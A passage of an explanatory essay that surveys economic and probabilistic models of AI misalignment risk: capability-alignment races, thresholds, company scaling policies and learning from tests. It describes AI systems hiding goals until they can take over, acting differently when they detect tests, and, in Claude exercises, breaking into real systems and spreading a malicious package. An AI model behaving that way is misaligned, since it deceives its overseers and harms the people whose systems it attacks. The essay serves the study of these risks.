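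Popular accounts often drop these conditions. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents the paper as a reason to think slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, and omits transition risk. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, quotes a passage from the paper's 2025 version saying that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard increases more than proportionally with speed. The post then concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The passage doesn't support that, because slowing down is safer whenever the present speed is above the safest one.

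Unlike related models, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that safety should get more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. Its reason is that the tendency of richer societies to favour safety over growth seems consistent with the data.

### Which form fits misalignment

Gan applies both state risk and transition risk to misalignment. The state risk is that a deployed system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. The transition risk comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan assumes that each accounts for half of the hazard at full speed and that ζ is 1.

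Under those assumptions, slowing down helps only if people use the time to learn, so the productivity of safety research matters more than the pace itself. One rule Gan studies cuts capability research from 50% of a lab's computing power to 7.7% and raises safety research from 5% to 25%, so the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. Across ten versions of the scenario in which safety research works, rules of this kind lower the probability by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

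What drives that research forward also matters. If alignment improves with calendar time, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence, faster AI development means that people take each dangerous step earlier, when they know less. This is close to the counterexample above and to the launch model in Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk*. With Binder's background risk of 0.1% a year and a 10% risk from the steps still to come, a year's delay lowers total risk if it reduces that 10% to below about 9.9%.

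If alignment depends on research effort, society can speed up AI without extra danger as long as safety research speeds up equally. Doubling the pace of AI progress with the same number of safety researchers would halve the work done on each step. Hiring twice as many researchers might not make up for this, since some would duplicate each other's work.

The case for speed is strongest if researchers need powerful systems to make progress on alignment, both to study and to help with the work, as in Bostrom's burst of safety progress. Safety would then advance with A, and people would learn little from a long pause at a low level of capability. But this works only if researchers can trust the systems that help them, and making systems trustworthy is the problem they are trying to solve.

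Most fears about misalignment seem closer to a transition risk in which safety depends at least partly on time. In Carlsmith's and Bostrom's accounts, the main danger comes when developers build or launch systems more capable than any before. The state-risk result therefore gives little support for speeding up AI, but it is a good reason not to treat a pause as risk-free.

The planner's response to wealth is an even worse fit. It unfolds over decades of steady growth, while the AI Futures Project's worked example has a takeoff of 18 months. It also requires people to remain in control, and a misaligned system that had taken over key decisions would prevent the response just when the model relies on it. Growiec and Prettner point out that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising existential risk, people may never take measures to reduce that risk.

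### What could measure ζ

It is hard to estimate ζ from economic history. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant rate, any rise in the hazard must come from each advance being more dangerous than the last. Under constant growth, there are no periods of fast and slow progress to compare. AI development may be more informative, because its pace differs between companies and from year to year.

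The value of ζ depends on how much the risk of each step changes when developers have more time for it. If twice the time lowers the risk of each step by a tenth, doubling the speed multiplies that risk by 1/0.9, and ζ is about 1.15. If twice the time halves the risk, ζ is 2. If the extra time makes no difference, ζ is 1. A value below 1 would mean that moving faster makes each step safer, perhaps because one round of checks can cover several advances.

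Researchers could test this by planting faults in AI systems and giving auditors different amounts of time to find them. Suppose auditors missed 40% of the faults after one month and 20% after two. If the danger were proportional to the faults that remained, ζ would be 2. Companies could also compare serious failures per release with the time since the previous release, adjusting for how much more capable each new system was. That comparison would be less reliable, because a company in a hurry may look less carefully for failures.

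Until such measurements exist, the evidence is mainly opinion. In 17 of the 25 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. This suggests that they expect ζ to be above 1, but it doesn't show how far above.

Even a good estimate from small failures might not apply to catastrophic ones. When a fault appears in testing, developers can learn from it and correct it before the next release. But if a system hides its goals until it can escape control, developers get no such warning, and an extra month of ordinary testing might not reduce that risk at all.

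## Misalignment as a threshold that must be met in time

In models with a hazard rate, safety can improve a little at a time. Many people who fear an AI takeover instead describe a deadline. They think researchers have to learn how to align AI before anyone builds a system that people could not stop, and that a solution found a year after that would not help.

### Three kinds of threshold

Discussions of this deadline often run three thresholds together:

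- *The point of no return* is the level of capability above which people could not stop a misaligned system. It depends on the world's defences as well as on the system, so better defences raise it.
- *Sufficient alignment skill* is what researchers would have to be able to do to make such a system safe. It depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody gets to choose it.
- *A risk limit* is the level of risk at which a decision-maker stops or refuses to start. Binder's launch rule, Jones's highest acceptable hazard and Gan's cap on monthly danger are all risk limits.

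A company that halts whenever it estimates a risk above 1% has set a risk limit, but it still may not know how close its systems are to the point of no return, or whether its alignment methods would work at that point.

The highest risk a planner will accept depends heavily on risk aversion (γ), as in Jones's models. If AI brings 30% growth and the discount rate is 3%, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5, and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) Jones's planner accepted several per cent at γ = 2. The difference arises mostly because the models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value, so further growth can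 hardly improve their lives.

### A race between capability and alignment

Let C be the date at which AI passes the point of no return, and A the date at which researchers have sufficient alignment skill. In the simplest model, catastrophe follows if capability comes first:

p(doom) = P(A > C)

Delaying capability by d years changes this to P(A > C + d). Growiec (2024) reasons this way, without the formula, in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*. He expects transformative AI within one to four decades and thinks more computing power won't solve alignment by itself. He doubts that even much better funding would produce a solution in time, so he wants policymakers to consider slowing AI progress too.

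How much a delay helps depends on the spread of A. Suppose two forecasters both think a solution is as likely as not within 15 years. One has a narrow forecast, with an 80% chance that the solution takes between 12 and 19 years. The other has a wide forecast, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 70. If both use a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time), they get these risks:

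| Capability arrives in | Risk, narrow forecast | Risk, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | almost 100% | 82% |
| 10 years | 98% | 63% |
| 15 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 8% | 41% |
| 25 years | 0.5% | 34% |

If capability is 15 years away, p(doom) is 50% in both the narrow and the wide forecast, but a five-year delay lowers it by 42 percentage points in the narrow forecast and by only 9 in the wide one. If capability is five years away, the same delay lowers it by 2 points in the narrow forecast and 19 in the wide one. A delay lowers the risk by the probability that alignment is solved during it. Someone who is sure that alignment will take about 15 years should therefore see little use in a short pause now, but a lot in a long one.

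Uncertainty about C smooths out these jumps. If capability is equally likely to arrive in 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, a five-year delay is worth 25 points in the narrow forecast and 12 in the wide one.

If capability is ten years away, doubling the speed of alignment research has the same effect as a ten-year delay, cutting the risk from 98% to 8% in the narrow forecast and from 63% to 41% in the wide one. But if researchers need more capable systems to make progress, a pause also delays the solution. If a five-year pause set the solution back by two and a half years, a 50% risk in the narrow forecast would fall to 22% instead of 8%.

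Binder's and Bostrom's launch models closely resemble this race. If an unsolved problem had the same chance of being solved each year, P(A > C) would fall by a constant proportion with each year of delay, as launch risk does in their models.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. Growiec and Prettner agree, and give this as one of six reasons to expect alignment to be hard. The argument has four premises:

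1. Someone will build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tried.
2. Until then, researchers can test their methods only on systems that lack this option.
3. Methods that work on those systems may fail on a system that has it.
4. If they fail then, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

Together these imply that researchers need methods that work the first time in conditions they have never tested, but not that researchers will fail. To argue that they will, Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers sometimes get a spacecraft right the first time because they have robust tools and strong theories, and that AI research has neither. This argument appears in a supplement to the book that a commenter reproduces under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he does not consider any of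 the difficulties impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith examines the argument and points out that a first try from which nobody can learn isn't always frightening, because failure may be very unlikely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water also has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The argument therefore depends on whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to stronger ones.

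#### Could one system take over?

Carlsmith thinks society should try to make the first premise false for single systems, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one of them. He separates four ways in which people could become vulnerable:

| Who could disempower humanity | How hard this is to prevent | What doom requires |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | Possible if power stays spread out | That system tries |
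| Several systems working together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Harder still, because blocking communication isn't enough | All of them seek power at nearly the same time |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Easier, because people can deal with each case in turn | All of them seek power, and people fail to correct them |

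Partial alignment is much more useful when a takeover needs several systems. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being willing to take over. If one is enough, the risk is 10%. If five have to act together and their motives are independent, the risk is 0.001%. But if all five share the same training, and a single flaw in it determines all their motives, the risk is 10% again. Having AI systems watch each other therefore works best when they are built by different developers or trained with different methods.

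A system with milder faults, such as occasional dishonesty, might also never try to seize power. One commenter on *A non-review* finds this only slightly reassuring, because developers still can't stop their current systems from lying or deleting people's code. The commenter would like to see nearly zero failures in these easier cases before anyone attempts the harder ones.

#### Gradual deployment

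Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of the country. People learn little from the test, because Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out.

In *A non-review*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replies that there will be many Bobs. He expects each generation of AI to do somewhat larger jobs than the last, as an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a real mayor. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and he expects to see failures that grow over time. In his view, if disaster happened anyway, people would have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

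Yudkowsky answers that a smooth path doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can study and a failure that "kills the observer". Another commenter adds that developers may catch one scheming system after another and improve their monitoring each time, but the first real test of that monitoring comes only when a system is able to take over. A system that had briefly decided not to think about takeover until it could succeed might pass every earlier test.

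Barak's objection is strong when misaligned goals affect ordinary work, since a system with such goals would often reveal them while it was still weak. It is weaker when a system understands its position and can wait to act. Barak doubts that one generation of systems would hide its aims for the benefit of a later one, but neither side can settle by argument how AI systems will develop. He also admits that people might explain away the failures they see.

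Gradual progress can greatly reduce the risk even if it doesn't remove the final test. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter guesses that three years of work on nearly human-level systems, before anyone had clearly superhuman ones, would make a takeover about a third as likely, which would reduce a 60% risk to about 20%.

#### Correcting mistakes

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early human-level systems build many safeguards to detect misalignment, then correct any they find. This strategy doesn't require them to solve alignment first. It gives them several tries, but only until the point of no return, after which the model can prevent the correction.

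The four premises are a good reason for unusual caution near the point of no return, but they don't supply a probability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98%. The argument's main lesson for the race is that people may not be able to tell whether A has arrived, so they could lose while believing they had won.

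### How much alignment is enough

Sammy Martin's scale of alignment difficulty gives the threshold for alignment skill ten possible heights. At level 1, systems turn out safe almost by default, and at level 10 nobody can align a superintelligent system at all. The levels between them correspond to increasingly demanding methods. The table groups them and adds made-up probabilities for two people who fund research:

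| Level | What would be enough | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Careful training with feedback from people and AI | 50% | 10% |
| 4–5 | AI that helps people supervise work they can't check alone | 30% | 15% |
| 6–7 | Tools for reading a system's internal processes, and experiments on dangerous but contained systems | 15% | 25% |
| 8–9 | A theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | 4% | 30% |
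| 10 | Nothing | 1% | 20% |

Suppose researchers have mastered level 3. Reaching level 5 would raise the optimist's chance of success by 30 percentage points and the pessimist's by 15. Going from level 5 to level 7 would add another 15 points for the optimist and 25 for the pessimist. If both steps cost the same, the optimist should spend the next dollar on supervision, while the pessimist should favour tools for reading systems' internal processes, as long as researchers can develop them without finishing the lower levels first.

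The resources each step requires can change this. According to *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to the original scale, progress takes more resources at higher levels, and so does checking that a method works. If the step from level 5 to level 7 took twice the resources of the step before it, the pessimist would gain 12.5 points from the same resources that gain 15 in the earlier step, and so should also start with supervision.

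Alignment research that falls short of the required level can do harm. Better training from human feedback makes systems more useful and speeds up capability progress, and it may hide misalignment instead of removing it. The follow-up gives a 2024 example in which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, told OpenAI's o1-preview model to pursue a goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose a different strategy during testing so that it would be deployed, and return to its goal afterwards. Apollo had set up the situation to produce such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But training that only improved the model's test answers would have made the problem harder to see. Research below the required level is still worth funding if later methods build on it, or if nobody else would do it.

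The height of the threshold also affects what governments should do. At levels 1 to 3, ordinary testing and incident reports can catch most problems, and careless or malicious users account for a larger share of the danger. At level 10, no alignment research can succeed, so the pessimist's risk can't fall below 20% however long the delay, unless people never build the system.

In Martin's account, however, researchers may only need to align systems that can reduce the danger from others, for example by improving cyberdefence or automating alignment research, rather than the most capable system imaginable. The alignment skill required therefore depends on how capable those protective systems have to be, which depends on how easily an attacker can overcome a defender.

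### Flaws that wait for a technology

The race has a single finishing line, but Growiec and Prettner describe AI systems that seem safe when they take control and become lethal later. In one case, the AI's goal leaves out something people need. It maximises some kinds of consumption and gives no weight to others, such as fresh water or breathable air. This does no harm while the two come together. Once someone invents a technology that separates them, the AI stops providing what its goal omits. If the technology arrives at time t_tech, the probability of survival is

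M(t) = 1 before t_tech, and 0 from then on

In another case, the goal is too broad and counts something deadly as good. The AI might produce bacteria that are excellent at making energy but fatal to people, or an addictive drug that nobody had imagined when its values became fixed. Humanity survives until the AI discovers how to make them. Dependence is a different danger. If people relied on an AI for machinery they no longer understood, and it stopped working, they might be unable to rebuild.

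A long safe period is weak evidence that an AI has none of these flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI in control has one, and that the technology that would expose it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next century. After 30 safe years, the chance that the flaw exists is still 41%. Faster technological progress would bring the disaster sooner without making it less likely. Alignment skill is therefore sufficient only if it keeps the AI safe when technologies arrive that didn't exist when it took control, or if it ensures that people can still correct the AI's goals.

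### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller disruptions weaken society, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

A decisive catastrophe starts with one extremely capable AI system that can reach nearly everything, and it accelerates quickly. An accumulative catastrophe develops more slowly, as many ordinary AI systems cause local problems that spread through particular parts of the economy, politics and the military and make each other worse.

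Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and household devices have become tools for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

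In this story, the threshold is the amount of damage that society can absorb, and it falls over time, so no system has to pass the point of no return. If a serious shock strikes once a decade on average, and the chance of never recovering from it rises from 0.1% to 5%, the hazard rate rises from 0.01% to 0.5% a year, even if the shocks get no larger. A pause in training new systems would do little to stop this, because the systems already in use would keep weakening society. A model of misalignment alone would also leave out much of the damage, which comes from people misusing AI that does what they ask.

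Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work, and suggests that simulations could help refine the hypothesis.

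Growiec and Prettner apply the distinction to their own cases. They class an AI whose goal omits or includes the wrong thing as a decisive risk, even if the harm comes late, and the mounting side effects of growth as accumulative. In one version, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, and an AI with fixed values does nothing to reduce it. If consumption starts at the subsistence level, humanity's expected survival after the takeover is

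√(π / (2εg))

years, where g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly growth raises the hazard. With g at 30% and ε at 0.0001, the hazard rises by only 0.003 percentage points a year, but extinction is eventually certain and comes after 229 years on average. Doubling the growth rate shortens this to 162 years. Unlike Kasirzadeh's story, this case does require an AI takeover first.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

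The leading AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy models above them until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It begins applying safeguards before models reach them and explicitly judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

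The original version of Anthropic's policy most closely resembled the race between capability and alignment. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to a planner's risk limit, because the company aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large.

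Passing one of these thresholds calls for safeguards, whereas passing the point of no return with a misaligned system means catastrophe. Companies can also choose and revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did with one of its own in May 2026, but they can't do this with the point at which a system becomes unstoppable. Carlsmith warns that they may not notice when they reach that point.

Many company thresholds also concern misuse, which is easier with an obedient model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must protect a model with "High" biological or chemical capability against theft and misuse. A model with "High" cyber capability probably also needs safeguards against misalignment, but only if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

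A useful threshold has to be well below the dangerous level of ability. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build new safeguards. Its models must then cross the threshold at least nine months before they become dangerous. If the measured ability doubles every five months, the threshold has to be less than a third of the dangerous level.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement fails this test. The threshold includes progress at five times the normal speed, sustained for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to respond. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined how to measure the speed-up and checks it without outside evaluators. It proposes halting when AI can complete tasks that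 take people two months, as measured by an independent body.

Even when companies can measure a threshold, they may not be able to tell whether a model has reached it. OpenAI had rated earlier models High for cybersecurity, and in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level. When OpenAI adopted its current framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at that level.

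## Misalignment as an unknown fact that use and testing can reveal

When OpenAI can't say whether an AI model has reached a dangerous level, the answer already exists, and better tests might find it. The same may be true of misalignment. Most of the risk models so far give the danger a known probability, as if it were decided by a lottery every year or at launch. A few treat it as a fact about the technology that nobody knows yet. In those risk models, people can learn that fact, and the best policy depends on how they learn it and whether they do so in time.

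### Chance and ignorance

Suppose two forecasters agree that advanced AI brings a 1% risk of extinction in its first year. The first is sure that the hazard rate is 1% in every year, which implies a 37% chance of surviving 100 years. The second thinks the systems are equally likely to be safe, with no hazard, or dangerous, with a hazard rate of 2% a year. The chance of surviving 100 years is 100% if they are safe and 14% if they are dangerous, so the second forecaster's overall estimate is 57%.

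Only the uncertain forecaster learns anything from survival:

| Safe years so far | Next year's risk, if the hazard is a known 1% | Chance that the systems are dangerous, if uncertain | Next year's risk, if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 0.2% |

A forecaster who is unsure whether the systems are dangerous would treat a safe century as evidence that they are not, because dangerous systems would probably have caused a catastrophe by then. Someone certain of the 1% risk would attribute the same century to good luck.

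For a single launch, as in the MTAIR model, only the average risk matters. Whether the risk comes from chance or ignorance matters when the danger recurs, or when someone can find out whether a system is safe before acting. The planner in Jones's simple model starts using AI only if the hazard is below 1.67% a year, so at a known 1% they would run it for a while. A test that showed which systems were safe would let them run those indefinitely and never start the dangerous ones.

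Survival can't serve as such a test, because extinction is the only possible bad news in this example. People can grow more confident as the years pass, but a useful warning has to come from smaller failures or from testing.

### Why slow adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that may or may not turn out to be harmful. Their model works as follows:

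1. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster.
2. With probability μ, the new technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year. Otherwise it never comes.
3. After a disaster, the new technology does more damage than it produces, and the damage is proportional to its capability.
4. Sectors then want to return to the old technology, but each one that has switched is stuck with probability η.

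While no disaster happens, the belief that one is coming falls from its starting value μ₀ according to Bayes' rule:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(-λt) / (1 - μ₀ + μ₀e^(-λt))

A sector should switch once the yearly gain from the new technology is larger than μ × λ × η × L, where L is the discounted loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ₀ is 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half. The starting hazard is therefore 1% a year, as in the forecasters' case. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The other entries follow from their formula:

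| Years without disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | all | all |

The planner in this model is risk-neutral and is cautious only because sectors that adopt the new technology may be unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the expected loss would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. If one sector in twenty got stuck instead of half of them, full adoption at 2.6% growth would take about 15 years.

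After the first few decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that it also becomes harmful faster. The other is that when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This conclusion holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good. If the technology would still be worth something after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster.

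Private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In an example where the damage each firm bears is the square root of the damage to society, the formula implies that firms adopt in 92% of sectors after 30 years instead of 29%. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax that differs between sectors, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

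The model fits misalignment less well than it fits misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman consider disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, and they set μ₀ by doubling a survey figure for existential risk to allow for these lesser harms. In the model, gradual adoption protects people because if AI fails in one sector, the others can still stop using it. But a system capable of taking over wouldn't need to be in every sector, so the number of sectors using AI may matter much less than whether anyone is running that system at all.

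### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have switched, so society learns simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm appears only when people use the technology.

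His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a damage d that is larger than b. Learning by doing means that if a planner adopts a share x of the technology in the first period, any harm comes to light with probability x. Without learning, the planner adopts only if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d. With learning by doing and the option to withdraw, full adoption is worthwhile up to

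μ = (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

where β is the weight on the later period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the same draft lead to a plus.)

Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and β is 0.9. The limit is 25% without learning and 39% with it. The table shows how much of the technology a planner should adopt at first, for three beliefs about the chance of harm. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm if it exists.

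| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | all | 69% | none yet |
| 27% | none | all | 45% | none yet |
| 35% | none | all | none | none yet |

The same belief and the same stakes can lead to advice ranging from full adoption to none. A planner who thinks harm is 27% likely would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn. If use can reveal harm, the planner should try some of it, even when adoption is irreversible, because a trial without visible harm would justify going further. If laboratory tests can provide the evidence instead, it's better to wait for the results. Whether to speed up or slow down therefore depends on where the evidence comes from, and Acemoglu and Lensman make an assumption about that source.

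Gans also finds that, when adoption is reversible, preparing to limit harm can reduce the value of learning by doing. Discovering damage early matters less if governments can repair it cheaply.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments make sense for the harms he mostly discusses, such as lost jobs and misinformation, because society would survive the trial and could act on the result. The case for them is much weaker when the system might escape the experiment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator either release an algorithm immediately or test it in a sandbox, and after a test either release or withdraw it. This also works only if the algorithm can still be withdrawn.

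### Bostrom's tests

Bostrom's timing formula assumes that the decision-maker knows the launch risk, but a later part of the same paper drops that assumption. There, a system's risk when it first becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20%. A system whose current risk is r fails the test with probability r.

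Before the first test, the average risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. If the system passes and more safety work leads to a second pass, the estimate falls to 13%.

These tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at telling smaller risks apart. Bostrom says they separate "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible". A system with a 5% risk is 95 times as likely to pass as one with a 99% risk, but a system with a 10% risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20% risk. It would take about 20 passes in a row for the evidence to favour 10% over 20% by ten to one.

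The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. Testing adds only a little to expected welfare in Bostrom's calculations, partly because he makes the tests rare and insensitive. With the burst of safety progress described earlier, only two tests take place in the first 1.3 years of a pause. He notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix, and that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

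### When the evidence comes too late

In all three models, learning about misalignment helps only if the evidence arrives before the irreversible loss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, a disaster strikes while many sectors can still switch back to the old technology. In Gans's, the harm shows up in the first period and the planner adjusts in the second. In Bostrom's, the system fails a test before launch. If the first clear sign of misalignment is a successful takeover, the evidence comes too late to prevent the loss in any of them.

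In Bostrom's model, the chance of failing a test depends only on the risk. His tests are therefore also open to the earlier objection that a misaligned system may behave well until it is free to act.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous one 90% of the time. One pass lowers the chance of danger from 50% to 9%, and ten independent passes make it negligible. Now suppose half of all dangerous systems recognise every test and behave safely during it. One pass lowers the chance only to 35%, and ten passes lower it to 33%, where it stays after any further passes. Repeated testing can rule out dangerous systems that pass by luck, but not those that recognise the tests, so researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to read the system's internal processes.

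In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could lead to a loss of control. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", although much of the evidence comes from artificial set-ups. They rated situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the strongest study found evidence against it. The second rating would weaken the objection, but the reviewed systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that their ratings provide little evidence about more capable ones. The ratings also describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

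### What a laboratory assessment measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

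The four incidents took place in seven runs. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and counted how often its models took at least one severely harmful action. Depending on what one divides by, the results give very different rates:

| What the rate covers | Runs with harmful actions |
|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 7, or 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, from the first search | 6, or 1 in 23,500 |
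| Simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

None of these figures is the probability that Claude is misaligned. The widest search covered many kinds of tasks, most of which gave the models no occasion to attack anyone. In the simulated exercise, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The results also depend on the scenario. When Anthropic tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried, while Claude Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs.

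To get from such a rate to a yearly hazard of catastrophe, one would need something like

h = N × q × c

where N is the number of times a year that the provoking conditions arise, q is the share of those cases in which the model acts harmfully, and c is the chance that a harmful act leads to an existential catastrophe. The simulated exercise gives a rough value for q. Suppose q is 33% and N is 1,000. If c is one in a million, the hazard is 0.03% a year, and if c is one in 10,000, it is 3.3%. Nobody has measured N or c. Seven runs without a catastrophe say almost nothing about c, since at the usual 95% confidence level they are consistent with any value up to 35%.

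Anthropic's description of the incidents gives better reasons to think c was tiny in these cases. The models kept to their assigned exercise, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. But those reasons apply only to these models. The formula also treats runs as independent, although copies of one model may share a flaw. A million harmless runs could mean that the model is safe, or that none of the runs gave it a reason to act harmfully.

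In every run of the simulated exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model's output had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that detects a test may therefore behave worse in it than it would in real use. Anthropic warns that models may also behave better when they detect a test, so tests could overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in real use.

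The incidents are partly encouraging as an example of learning, because they exposed a problem while it could still be corrected, as Gans's model requires. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to train Claude Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. But Anthropic's pre-release audit had not warned of misalignment this severe, and its first search missed one of the four incidents.

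Anthropic had seen something similar with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's risk report on that model gives its main findings in words rather than as a yearly probability. One finding, for example, is that the model appeared to be the company's best-aligned so far. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour alignment review, when Anthropic's staff were using the model internally under monitoring. The institute argues for relying more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Both would produce evidence sooner, provided that the early stages are safe.

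### What a survey measures

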